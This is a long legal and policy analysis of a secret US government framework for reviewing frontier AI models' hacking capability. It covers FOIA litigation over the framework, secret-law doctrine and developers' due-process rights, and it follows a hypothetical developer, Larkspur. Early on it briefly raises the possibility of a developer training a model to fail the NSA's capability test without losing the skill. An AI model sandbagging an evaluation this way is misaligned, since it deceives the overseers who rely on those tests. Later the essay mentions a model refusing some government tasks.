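A secret rule would not have worked for BIS, because chipmakers, distributors and customs officers all had to apply it. The NSA has much less need for others to apply its threshold, since it deals directly with a handful of developers. Publication also let anyone with a data sheet see that the A800 fell outside the BIS rule, so outside experts could explain the gap and suggest how to close it. If the NSA's test has a similar gap, only people with access to the test can point it out.

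A secret rule change in 2023 would have been worse for Nvidia than a secret rule in 2022. Nvidia would have learned that a chip it had sold lawfully for a year now needed a licence, but not whether speed, transfer rate or size was the reason. Larkspur would be in the same position if a new version of Heron were covered when the old one was not.

Nvidia complied with the rule by selling the A800, a chip with a slower connection, though the chip is usually described as a loophole. The rule was at fault because the slower connection didn't reduce the chip's usefulness enough. Similarly, a developer might train its model to score below the NSA's threshold for hacking skill. This gives officials what they want if the model has really lost the skill, but not if it has only learned to fail the test.

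### Keeping up without losing the rule

Officials need to move quickly. If an agency had proposed a threshold based on AISI's expert challenges in March 2025, when no model could pass any of them, and then spent a year on public comment, the best model would have passed most of them by the time the agency finished. A fixed number in a statute would probably have become just as outdated.

But BIS also changed its chip controls quickly, and it published them. It used interim final rules, which take effect first and invite comments afterwards. Although Congress had exempted BIS from taking comments, BIS still published the figures and explained in 2023 why it was changing them. An exemption from public comment is therefore no reason to keep the resulting rules secret. Similarly, the European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act through a published legal act.

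That the framework is still evolving is a poor reason to withhold it, because officials could publish a dated version and replace it when it changed. They might reply that companies and courts would hold them to the published version, which would make the next change harder. That is a real drawback, but it arises because companies could rely on what was published, and officials could reduce it by stating in the document that they expect to revise it.

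The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in August that the unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law. Because the test is classified, outsiders may be unable to recognize an improper change. For example, an official who disliked a company could lower the threshold the week before its launch and raise it again afterwards, and this would look like routine maintenance. No public evidence suggests that this has happened.

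A developer could not reliably detect a change in the criteria by submitting the same model twice if the model was near the threshold. In the earlier 40-task example, a model with a true success rate of 55% had a 32% chance of designation. Two tests of that model would give different results about 44% of the time, even if the criteria stayed the same.

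## What the government has withheld, and on what grounds

The order that the White House published describes only the benchmarking process in section 3(a) as classified. Nothing in it classifies the framework. An official appeared to confirm this on 3 August, when the White House announced that the framework was complete. The official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

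Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for a record, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Agencies don't have to publish every unclassified document, but they can't refuse a request just because they would rather not publicize the record.

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why the framework was private. People familiar with the 4 August briefing recalled officials mentioning national security and saying the document was still evolving. The government gave its first formal reasons on 30 October, and only because of a lawsuit.

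### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests on 7 August to ONCD, BIS, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the framework's legal authority. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the order, where the government and companies coordinate repairs to software flaws.

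Protect Democracy left the most sensitive material out of its request. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group was not seeking classified information, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were "not the subject of these requests". The arguments for keeping test tasks secret therefore apply to this request only where the framework repeats something from the test. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to release any parts of a document that they could separate from the secret parts.

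ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request. OSTP asked Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four in federal court in Washington. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September.

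The deadline was tight because Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depends on, and because new models were going through review every few weeks. Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026), in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, conceded that courts rarely grant preliminary injunctions in FOIA cases, but cited several cases in which they did. In one, in 2006, a judge set a deadline for records about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping so that the records could inform congressional hearings.

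OSTP responded quickly, releasing 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages by mid-September. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE offers to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents "despite" an agreement made that month. The word "despite" may be a little unfair, because Protect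 Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus she expected an agreement on a production schedule. If the government agreed only to a schedule, it could comply by responding on time without releasing any documents.

### The 60 pages

ONCD answered on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies, with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and were withholding every page.

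| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged internal documents) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

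The index has no entry for the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Of the 28 messages, 27 are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department, which may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June about Mythos 5.

The draft order dates from three days after Trump called off the signing ceremony and nine days before he signed, so it might show how the government's 90 days of access became 30. The agencies listed it as their answer to the request for records of the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It reportedly includes a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. If the search was thorough, these four agencies have no separate document setting out the legal basis for either programme, perhaps because nobody thought a voluntary scheme needed one.

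### Customer lists and cyber threats

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government on an assurance of privacy. The government says it withheld the 28 messages because the partners' names came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. This is a good argument for withholding the names, since a rival would want to know which banks are waiting for OpenAI's next model.

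The argument is weaker for withholding whole messages. A company supplied the customer list, but officials decided which customers to clear. They could black out the names and release the rest, including the date, the sender and any conditions. Some messages may contain little except names, leaving almost nothing to release, but it would be surprising if that were true of all 28.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to keep secret. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report attacks to it. The Act requires agencies to withhold the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with them. An indicator might be the address of a server hackers are using, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks it.

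Neither the framework nor the messages fit this description well. The description covers information that companies give the government, but officials wrote the framework and showed it to companies. Companies did send the government customer lists, but a list of hospitals does not describe an attack. Officials could argue that giving hospitals early access to a model is a defensive measure, because the hospitals will use it to repair their systems. That would stretch the term a long way, since the Act is about measures applied to a computer system, not decisions about who may buy a product.

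Congress had set the 2015 Act's protections to expire on 30 September, but this barely weakens the government's claim. The Act still protects information that companies shared before that date, and the latest record in the index is from 17 September.

Intelligence agencies usually have a stronger basis for using Exemption 3. The Department of Justice summarises a 2025 case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used it, together with Exemption 1, to protect intelligence sources and methods. The NSA has its own, even broader statute covering its activities in general. But Protect Democracy did not send the NSA a request, and the October letter relies on the 2015 Act instead.

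### Drafts, advice and the president's papers

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The letter cites three privileges under it. The deliberative process privilege protects drafts and advice prepared before a decision, so that officials can be frank with one another. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege protects exchanges between the president and his close advisers about presidential decisions.

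The draft order clearly fits this exemption because it came before the decision, reportedly contains discussion with government lawyers, and concerned something only the president could sign. Gizmodo published an earlier draft in May, but the government usually keeps its privilege after a leak.

The deliberative process privilege is much harder to apply to the framework, because it does not protect final policies and a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Officials can reply that they are still revising it, but agencies revise final policies too, so revision alone does not show that the framework is a draft.

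The framework also has to be an internal document. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court ordered the release of documents that Native American tribes and the Interior Department had exchanged about water rights. The Court found that the exchanges were not internal because the tribes wanted the water for themselves. AI companies have a similar interest in the framework, and Axios reported that they sent back edits to a draft.

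That leaves the presidential communications privilege, which can protect even a final document. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations v. US Citizenship and Immigration Services*, the Department of Homeland Security used it to withhold an entire report that a 2017 executive order had called for on standards for vetting foreign visitors. But that report was for the government's own use, while the framework tells companies how to deal with the government. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected the privilege for a presidential directive on foreign aid, saying the government was asking to govern by "secret law". The directive was final, unclassified and widely circulated among agencies.

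### Can a voluntary framework be secret law?

Secret law means final policies that an agency applies to people without letting them read them. FOIA restricts secret law by requiring agencies to publish their general policies, or at least make them available, without waiting for a request. If someone requests a final policy, Exemption 5 normally does not protect it from disclosure.

Courts have found that agency documents can be secret law even if they don't order anyone to do anything. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board had to release memos explaining his refusal to bring a case, because a refusal ended the matter for the person who had complained. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), an appeals court ordered the department to release its lawyers' memos on price controls.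 The department described the memos as informal advice that bound no one, but the court found that staff relied on them as precedents. The access professionals' society ASAP (2025) summarised a 2024 ruling that the Office of Legal Counsel must disclose opinions settling disputes between agencies, because the law against secret law "casts a wider net" than the office had supposed. The Justice Department appealed.

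The framework is arguably not law, because a developer can ignore it without penalty. On this view, the seven pages are the terms of an offer, and the government has no more duty to publish them than a company has to publish a draft contract.

FOIA's publication duties cover statements of policy as well as binding rules. Officials' best excuse for writing the framework without public comment is that it is only a policy statement, but if they use that excuse, they are supposed to make the framework public.

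Developers may also have little freedom to ignore the framework, given what happened to Anthropic in June. But nobody has shown what happens to a developer that refuses review, so a judge could still treat the framework as voluntary.

The word "voluntary" is least convincing for the customers. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, chose to take part, but the three customers whom officials rejected as partners made no such choice. A government decision keeps them from getting the model early, and they cannot read the standard behind it. If the framework contains criteria for choosing partners, those criteria are much closer to secret law than the parts about what a developer may submit. If it contains none, officials were clearing partners without written criteria, and FOIA cannot help, because it only gives access to existing records.

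Winning the secret-law argument would probably defeat Exemption 5, but it would not be enough to get the framework released. FOIA's exemptions also apply to the duty to publish, and courts have not generally used the secret-law doctrine to order the release of properly classified material. If the government is right about Exemption 1, it can keep the framework secret even if the framework is law.

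### Unclassified in August, classified in October

Exemption 1 protects only information properly classified under an executive order, so by claiming it the government asserts that someone with the authority to do so has classified the framework. The government argued in the letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

The phrase "grave damage" does not quite match either standard in Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification. Under that order, information is Secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may be careless drafting, but the level matters because, if the framework were Top Secret, very few employees of AI companies could lawfully have seen it.

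There are several ways to reconcile the letter with what the official said in August. One is that the official was wrong or speaking loosely. The remark was about "things" in general, and Axios did not name the official.

Another possibility is that the framework was unclassified in August and somebody classified it later. The government can legally do this even after receiving a FOIA request, as long as it has not already released the information to the public. But the 2009 order requires the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official to take part in or direct the work, and each document must be considered separately. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The ban on restraining competition matters here because some AI companies have seen the framework and their rivals haven't.

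A third possibility is that only part of the framework is classified. That part might include the NSA's threshold or a description of the secure environment where models stay during a review. Officials would be right to remove that description because it would help a thief. But FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate, and the government claims that it cannot separate anything in the seven pages. Press reports have already revealed some of the contents, such as the exclusion of open-weight models. Even ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies call for publication, concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions".

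The 2009 order also lets officials classify a collection of facts that are individually harmless. This provision probably offers the best national security argument for withholding the 28 messages. A complete list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show foreign spies where to steal that access, and which hospitals and power companies had not yet had a chance to repair their systems. Classifying emails that officials had sent to companies is still strange, because ordinary email is not an approved way to send classified information and the partners presumably had to learn that they had been chosen. The index may describe messages sent over a secure system, or officials may have classified the list only after compiling it.

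The August ban on scanning or photographing the framework doesn't show whether the framework is classified, because people also restrict copying of unclassified documents they don't want published. The ban may still help the government in court. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), an appeals court let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs that an ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council, because she had not released them to the public.

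The first page of the framework would settle most of this, because a classified document is supposed to show its classification level, the name or position of the person who classified it, the reason, and a date for declassification. If the framework had those markings on 31 July, the official in August was mistaken. If somebody added them after 7 August, the government would need to explain what had changed.

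Judges usually defer to the government about what would harm national security. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA litigation, an agency can win on its written statements alone if they are reasonably detailed and the information logically fits the exemption. It can lose that advantage if the record contains contrary evidence or evidence of bad faith. Protect Democracy quoted the August remark in its complaint as evidence of this kind. But an anonymous comment to a reporter is weak evidence, and a sworn statement from the person who classified the framework would probably outweigh it. The judge could also ask to read the document in private, which would not take long.

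Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A win for Protect Democracy might come too late to help developers much. The group requested the text that the White House said it had completed by 1 August. If officials have revised the framework since then, someone may have to file a new request for the current version.

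## Whether a developer is owed notice, reasons and a hearing

Protect Democracy asked for the framework under a law that gives every member of the public the same rights. A developer whose model the NSA has designated might have a stronger claim under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and companies count as persons. Where the clause applies, officials normally have to tell the developer what they are doing and why, and consider its reply.

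A court would first ask whether the developer has an interest that the clause protects and whether the government has taken it away. It would decide what procedure the government should have followed only if the answer to both questions was yes. Most complaints about the secret test concern procedure, but a developer that sued over designation alone would probably lose before the court considered that issue.

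### What the developer has lost

Property in this sense includes anything a person has a legal claim to, such as a benefit that a statute says he must receive, but not something he only hopes to get. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university teacher on a one-year contract had no property interest in a second year, so the university could decline to rehire him without giving reasons.

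Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, owns its model Heron and can normally sell it to whomever it likes. Designation does not change Larkspur's ownership or its freedom to sell. Section 3 of the order gives officials no power to stop a sale, and no law entitles Larkspur to a finding that Heron is not covered. If officials did stop the sale, or kept a copy of Heron's parameters after the review, Larkspur could identify property it had lost.

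The clause also protects liberty. This can include a person's reputation, but only when the government damages it while taking away a legal right. Lawyers call this "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor shops that a woman drank too much, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first.

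The label "covered frontier model" is hardly derogatory. It means that officials think the model is exceptionally good at hacking, and some buyers might pay more for that. The order also does not require anyone to announce a designation, so most customers would never hear of it.

Larkspur could not demand a hearing on where the threshold should be. When Colorado raised the valuation of all property in Denver by 40%, the Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that individual owners had no right to be heard, because government could not function if everyone affected by a general rule could insist on it. At most, Larkspur could dispute whether Heron meets the threshold. The distinction between a general rule and a decision about one company is less convincing when the threshold affects only half a dozen companies, and an official who lowered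 it to catch Heron would in effect be making a decision about Larkspur.

The three customers whom officials rejected as partners have a weaker case. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to public payments, so about 180 residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the decision was about the home and affected them only indirectly. A rejected hospital could reply that officials ruled on the hospital itself, but it would still need a legal claim to early access to Heron, which it doesn't have.

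### Weighing the developer's interest against the government's

If a developer can show that the government has deprived it of something, the court applies the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his questionnaire and reports from his doctors. It had sent him its reasons and let him answer in writing, but he wanted a hearing in person before the payments ended. The Supreme Court decided that the hearing could come afterwards. It weighed how much the benefits mattered to him, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much a better one would help, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government.

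A developer's interest is mostly commercial. Eldridge faced more than a year without disability payments before his hearing, so judges may not worry much about a company waiting a month. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described Anthropic's possible losses in its dispute with the Pentagon as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Those losses could have run to billions of dollars. But a month is a long time for a product that rivals may overtake by the summer, and a firm of Larkspur's size might not survive losing its launch customers.

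The risk of a mistake helps the developer's case more. In the earlier 40-task example, a model with a true success rate of 55% belongs below the threshold but has a 32% chance of being designated, even if the testers do everything right. Suppose the NSA let designated developers demand a second test with 40 new tasks, and dropped the designation if the model fell short. The chance of wrongly designating this model would fall to about 10% (0.32 × 0.32), but a model with a true rate of 65%, which should be designated, would be designated only 64% of the time instead of 80%. Testing every model on all 80 tasks and requiring 48 successes would improve on the single 40-task test in both respects, lowering the first model's chance of designation to about 22% and raising the second's to about 85%.

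Judges would leave the design of the test to the NSA, but they could ask whether the developer had a way to point out an error. Larkspur knows Heron better than the testers do. If Larkspur learned that the testers had switched off Heron's filters or given Heron an unusual token budget, it might see at once why the score was so high, and it could explain this in a letter. The Supreme Court thought Eldridge did not need to appear in person partly because his case depended on medical reports, and test results are at least as easy to dispute in writing.

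The government has a strong interest in keeping the tasks secret, and a court would almost certainly respect it. That interest does not extend to the fact that Heron is covered, and it is weaker for the number of attempts or the settings.

Urgency is harder for the government to claim. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize poultry they believed was rotten and hear the owner's objections later. A model on public sale that can break into hospital networks is similar, because each day might bring an attack. A model awaiting release is usually less urgent, because officials can have it for up to 30 days before it reaches the trusted partners, which is plenty of time to send Larkspur a letter and wait a week for the answer.

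### What courts have required in security cases

The case most like a developer's involved Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Barack Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had presented its arguments to the committee without knowing which evidence it needed to answer.

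In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls owned the projects under state law and that the government had deprived it of them without due process. The government owed Ralls notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government argued that Ralls had accepted the risk by completing the purchase without requesting a review, which was voluntary at the time. The court disagreed because Ralls's ownership did not depend on whether it had requested one. A developer that launched without consulting the NSA could make the same argument if officials then stopped its sales. But the court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence to Ralls, and it would not review the president's judgment of the risk. Ralls settled in 2015 and sold the projects.

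*National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) concerned an Iranian opposition group with an office in Washington. Without warning, the State Department had designated the group as an alias of a foreign terrorist organisation. Banks had to freeze its money, and supporting it became a crime. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had to give notice before the designation, disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply, unless it could show a particular need for surprise, such as a risk that the group would move its money before the freeze. The group had these rights because it was present in the United States, so a foreign company with no presence or property there could not count on them. The court left the designation in force while the department reconsidered, and the group stayed on the list until 2012.

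In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen travellers had been unable to board flights, and when they complained, officials refused to tell them whether they were on the no-fly list. A federal judge in Oregon held that the government had to tell them their status, give reasons they could respond to and consider their evidence. Where the reasons were classified, officials had to consider providing an unclassified summary or disclosing them to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list and gave the others limited explanations. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, accepted the revised procedure without requiring full reasons or a live hearing. Judges give more weight to the right to travel than to a product launch, so a developer would probably get no more than these travellers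 did.

Xiaomi won its case against the Defense Department without relying on due process. In January 2021 the department listed the Chinese phone maker as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department cited Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI and a Chinese government award for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which Xiaomi's founder and some 500 other entrepreneurs had received. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a federal judge in Washington suspended the restrictions because the department probably could not justify them with such thin evidence. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported. The ruling was preliminary, but the government removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

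Courts applied these ideas three times in August 2026, to companies on a newer version of the same list. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that a judge barred the department from enforcing its listing of the pharmaceutical company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the government's reasons factually deficient. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the D.C. Circuit rejected the drone maker DJI's due-process claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) but revived its claim that the listing was arbitrary.

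Four days later, the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) held that the department should have warned Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, before listing it. The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts, so the company met the stigma-plus test. The court also refused to assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference. But 凤凰网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026) noted that the 2024 listing would stay in force while the department went through the proper steps.

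### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The same questions came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military use of its model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

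On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit. Neither statute relates to the order's "covered frontier model", but the cases show how judges currently treat an American AI developer that claims a right to be heard.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials had publicly labelled the company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which satisfied the stigma-plus test. Lin did not decide whether the company had also lost property.

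She then applied *Mathews*. The case for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding before the designation, but it first saw the reasoning during the lawsuit. It had known that the department disliked its contract terms, but that had not given it a chance to answer the claim about sabotage.

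Lin also found no urgency that would justify acting without prior notice, because the department decided when to deploy any future version of Claude. Nor did secrecy justify it, because the government had filed the whole record of its decision on the court's public docket. Lin accepted that the statute would often allow designation without prior notice, for instance in a real emergency or against a foreign actor without constitutional rights. Anthropic also won on its free speech claim and on its claim that the designation violated the statute and lacked a reasonable basis.

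The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026). The statute at issue normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but lets an agency head delay both for an urgent national security interest. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the due-process claim because, in his view, the department had promptly told Anthropic of the decision and the reasons for it, and had given the company a fair chance to contest it afterwards.

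According to its court brief, Anthropic (2026) received the notice on 4 March and the written determination on 19 March. It had the government's decision on reconsideration by 4 June. The panel was satisfied that this was prompt, though a company that loses three months of business before officials reconsider might disagree.

The panel also faced a more serious security concern. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and there was a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas thought the department had good reason to doubt that the model would work when needed. Lin had looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model and found none.

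*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that an ordinary licence restriction can now make a contractor a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent dealt entirely with the definition of such a risk. She did not dissent on due process, even though she wrote the *Ralls* opinion.

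On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's petition accuses Hegseth of skipping the notice and response that Congress required. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force for now because the panel refused in April to suspend it.

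Although the two rulings reached different results, neither court thought the department could designate Anthropic without ever giving it notice, reasons and a chance to reply. They disagreed on whether the department could designate the company first. A later panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule an earlier one, so *Hesai* still requires prior notice in that circuit when the government has no particular need for speed. An official who wants to designate a company before giving it notice can now cite the September ruling, but only if he can point to an urgent reason.

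### Obstacles to a lawsuit over AI review

The government would first argue that the developer handed over its model and agreed to wait voluntarily, so the government took nothing from it. A court would have to decide whether the company was free to refuse, and the events of June are the best evidence that it wasn't. Judges sometimes find coercion in requests that are officially voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission had no power to ban books, but its notices mentioned prosecution, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship. That was a free-speech case, and a developer would need similar proof of pressure, such as a message linking its launch date to export controls.

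Section 5(c) of the order, as the White House published it, says the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural", enforceable against the government. Larkspur therefore could not sue under the order over officials keeping Heron for 40 days or refusing to share their assessment. The section also makes it hard to argue that the order gave Larkspur a property interest in getting Heron back sooner or seeing the assessment.

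A due-process claim comes from the Constitution, so a president cannot cancel it by executive order. Even Congress must say so clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Lawfare made this point about one of the statutes in the Anthropic dispute, citing *Webster v. Doe* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the agency's director.

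A developer might instead argue, as Xiaomi did, that the designation is arbitrary. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows that claim only against a final action with legal consequences, and a designation under the order has no such consequences by itself. Even an informal instruction not to launch would have them. Lin treated Hegseth's social-media post as final action because it told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately.

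The 2018 law that let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick skip public comment also exempts export controls from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer that received a letter like Anthropic's could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but could not use the Act to argue that his reasons were weak. The government would also argue that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, as the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). Anthropic would have had a good answer to that in June, because its letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own staff.

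Judges defer to the executive more on national security judgments than on the procedure used to reach them. They are poorly placed to decide whether solving 24 tasks makes a model dangerous, and would probably accept the NSA's view, but they can tell without technical expertise whether anyone notified the developer. That is why companies such as Ralls have won on procedure when they could not challenge the security judgment itself.

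If the evidence is classified, the judge may read it without showing it to the developer. This is about to happen in DJI's case. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reported that a judge would examine the classified evidence against the company for the first time. Such a review protects DJI against an unsupported claim, but it is a poor way to find a technical mistake. A judge reviewing Heron's results alone could confirm that the score was above the threshold, but would be unlikely to notice that a bug had given the model extra access.

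The Ninth Circuit has gone further than the D.C. Circuit to reduce this problem. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2011), it held that officials who relied on classified evidence should have considered giving an Oregon charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost on that point because the court thought neither step would have changed the result.

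Cleared access may be practical for a large AI developer. According to Lin's ruling, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so officials could discuss classified details of a test with cleared staff at some developers. However, a clearance does not entitle its holder to see any particular document, and Larkspur may have no cleared staff.

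### What a court would probably require

No court has ruled on a designation under the order. The procedures a developer is likely owed depend much more on what officials do to it than on how secret their criteria are.

| What the government does | What a court would probably require |
|---|---|
| Designates a model whose developer takes part willingly | Nothing under the Constitution |
| Uses a threat to delay an unreleased model | Notice, unclassified reasons and a chance to reply in writing, before the delay |
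| Stops sales of a released model, with no urgent danger | The same, before sales stop |
| Stops sales of a released model because of an urgent danger | The same, promptly afterwards |
| Publicly labels an American developer a security risk and bars it from federal contracts | The same, beforehand unless officials can show real urgency |
| Rejects a customer as a trusted partner | Probably nothing |

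The second row is the least certain, because the developer would first have to prove the threat. If it could, the government would struggle to explain why it had no time to send a letter. The reasons would have to be specific enough for the developer to answer. Larkspur could not check a the claim that "Heron exceeds the classified threshold", but if it were told that Heron completed full break-ins with its filters off, it could ask about the test set-up. A California court might press officials for such a summary even if the score was classified. The D.C. Circuit would be more likely to accept whatever they could release without declassifying anything.

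Anthropic's case in June fits the fourth row if the danger was real. Officials had told the company about the jailbreak earlier on the day of the letter, and two weeks of talks followed, so the government could argue that it gave Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic could reply that officials did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, and that the flaw was not an emergency if other models on sale could do the same things. After the September ruling, the government would probably win that argument in Washington, but in California the outcome would depend on its evidence of urgency.

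A court would be unlikely to order a hearing with witnesses in any of these situations. It probably wouldn't require an independent decision-maker either, because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the case. Critics object that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, but a developer challenging that arrangement would need evidence of actual bias, such as a personal or financial interest in the result.

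Even a developer that wins its lawsuit might gain little. Ralls, the Iranian council and Hesai each won an order for better procedure, but none got the original decision reversed immediately. Hesai won two years and seven months after it was listed. A 30-day delay would end long before a court reached judgment, so Larkspur would have to ask for an emergency order within days of learning that Heron was covered, and persuade a judge to grant it before seeing most of the evidence.

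## How unpublished criteria affect planning and competition

Larkspur would already have paid to train Heron by the time it could ask a judge for an emergency order. Critics who call the process unpredictable argue that a developer should be able to tell, before paying for a training run, whether officials will review the resulting model.

Secrecy causes only part of this uncertainty. Larkspur cannot test a model it has not built yet, so it would have to estimate the result even if the NSA published its whole test. Secrecy makes that estimate much worse.

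Misjudging the chance of a review can be expensive even for a company that doesn't object to being reviewed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Larkspur can build Heron in two ways. A version with strong hacking skills would earn $30 million if it launched on time and $20 million if a review delayed it. A version with weaker skills would earn $24 million and would not interest officials. The strong version is the better choice if the chance of a review is below 60%.

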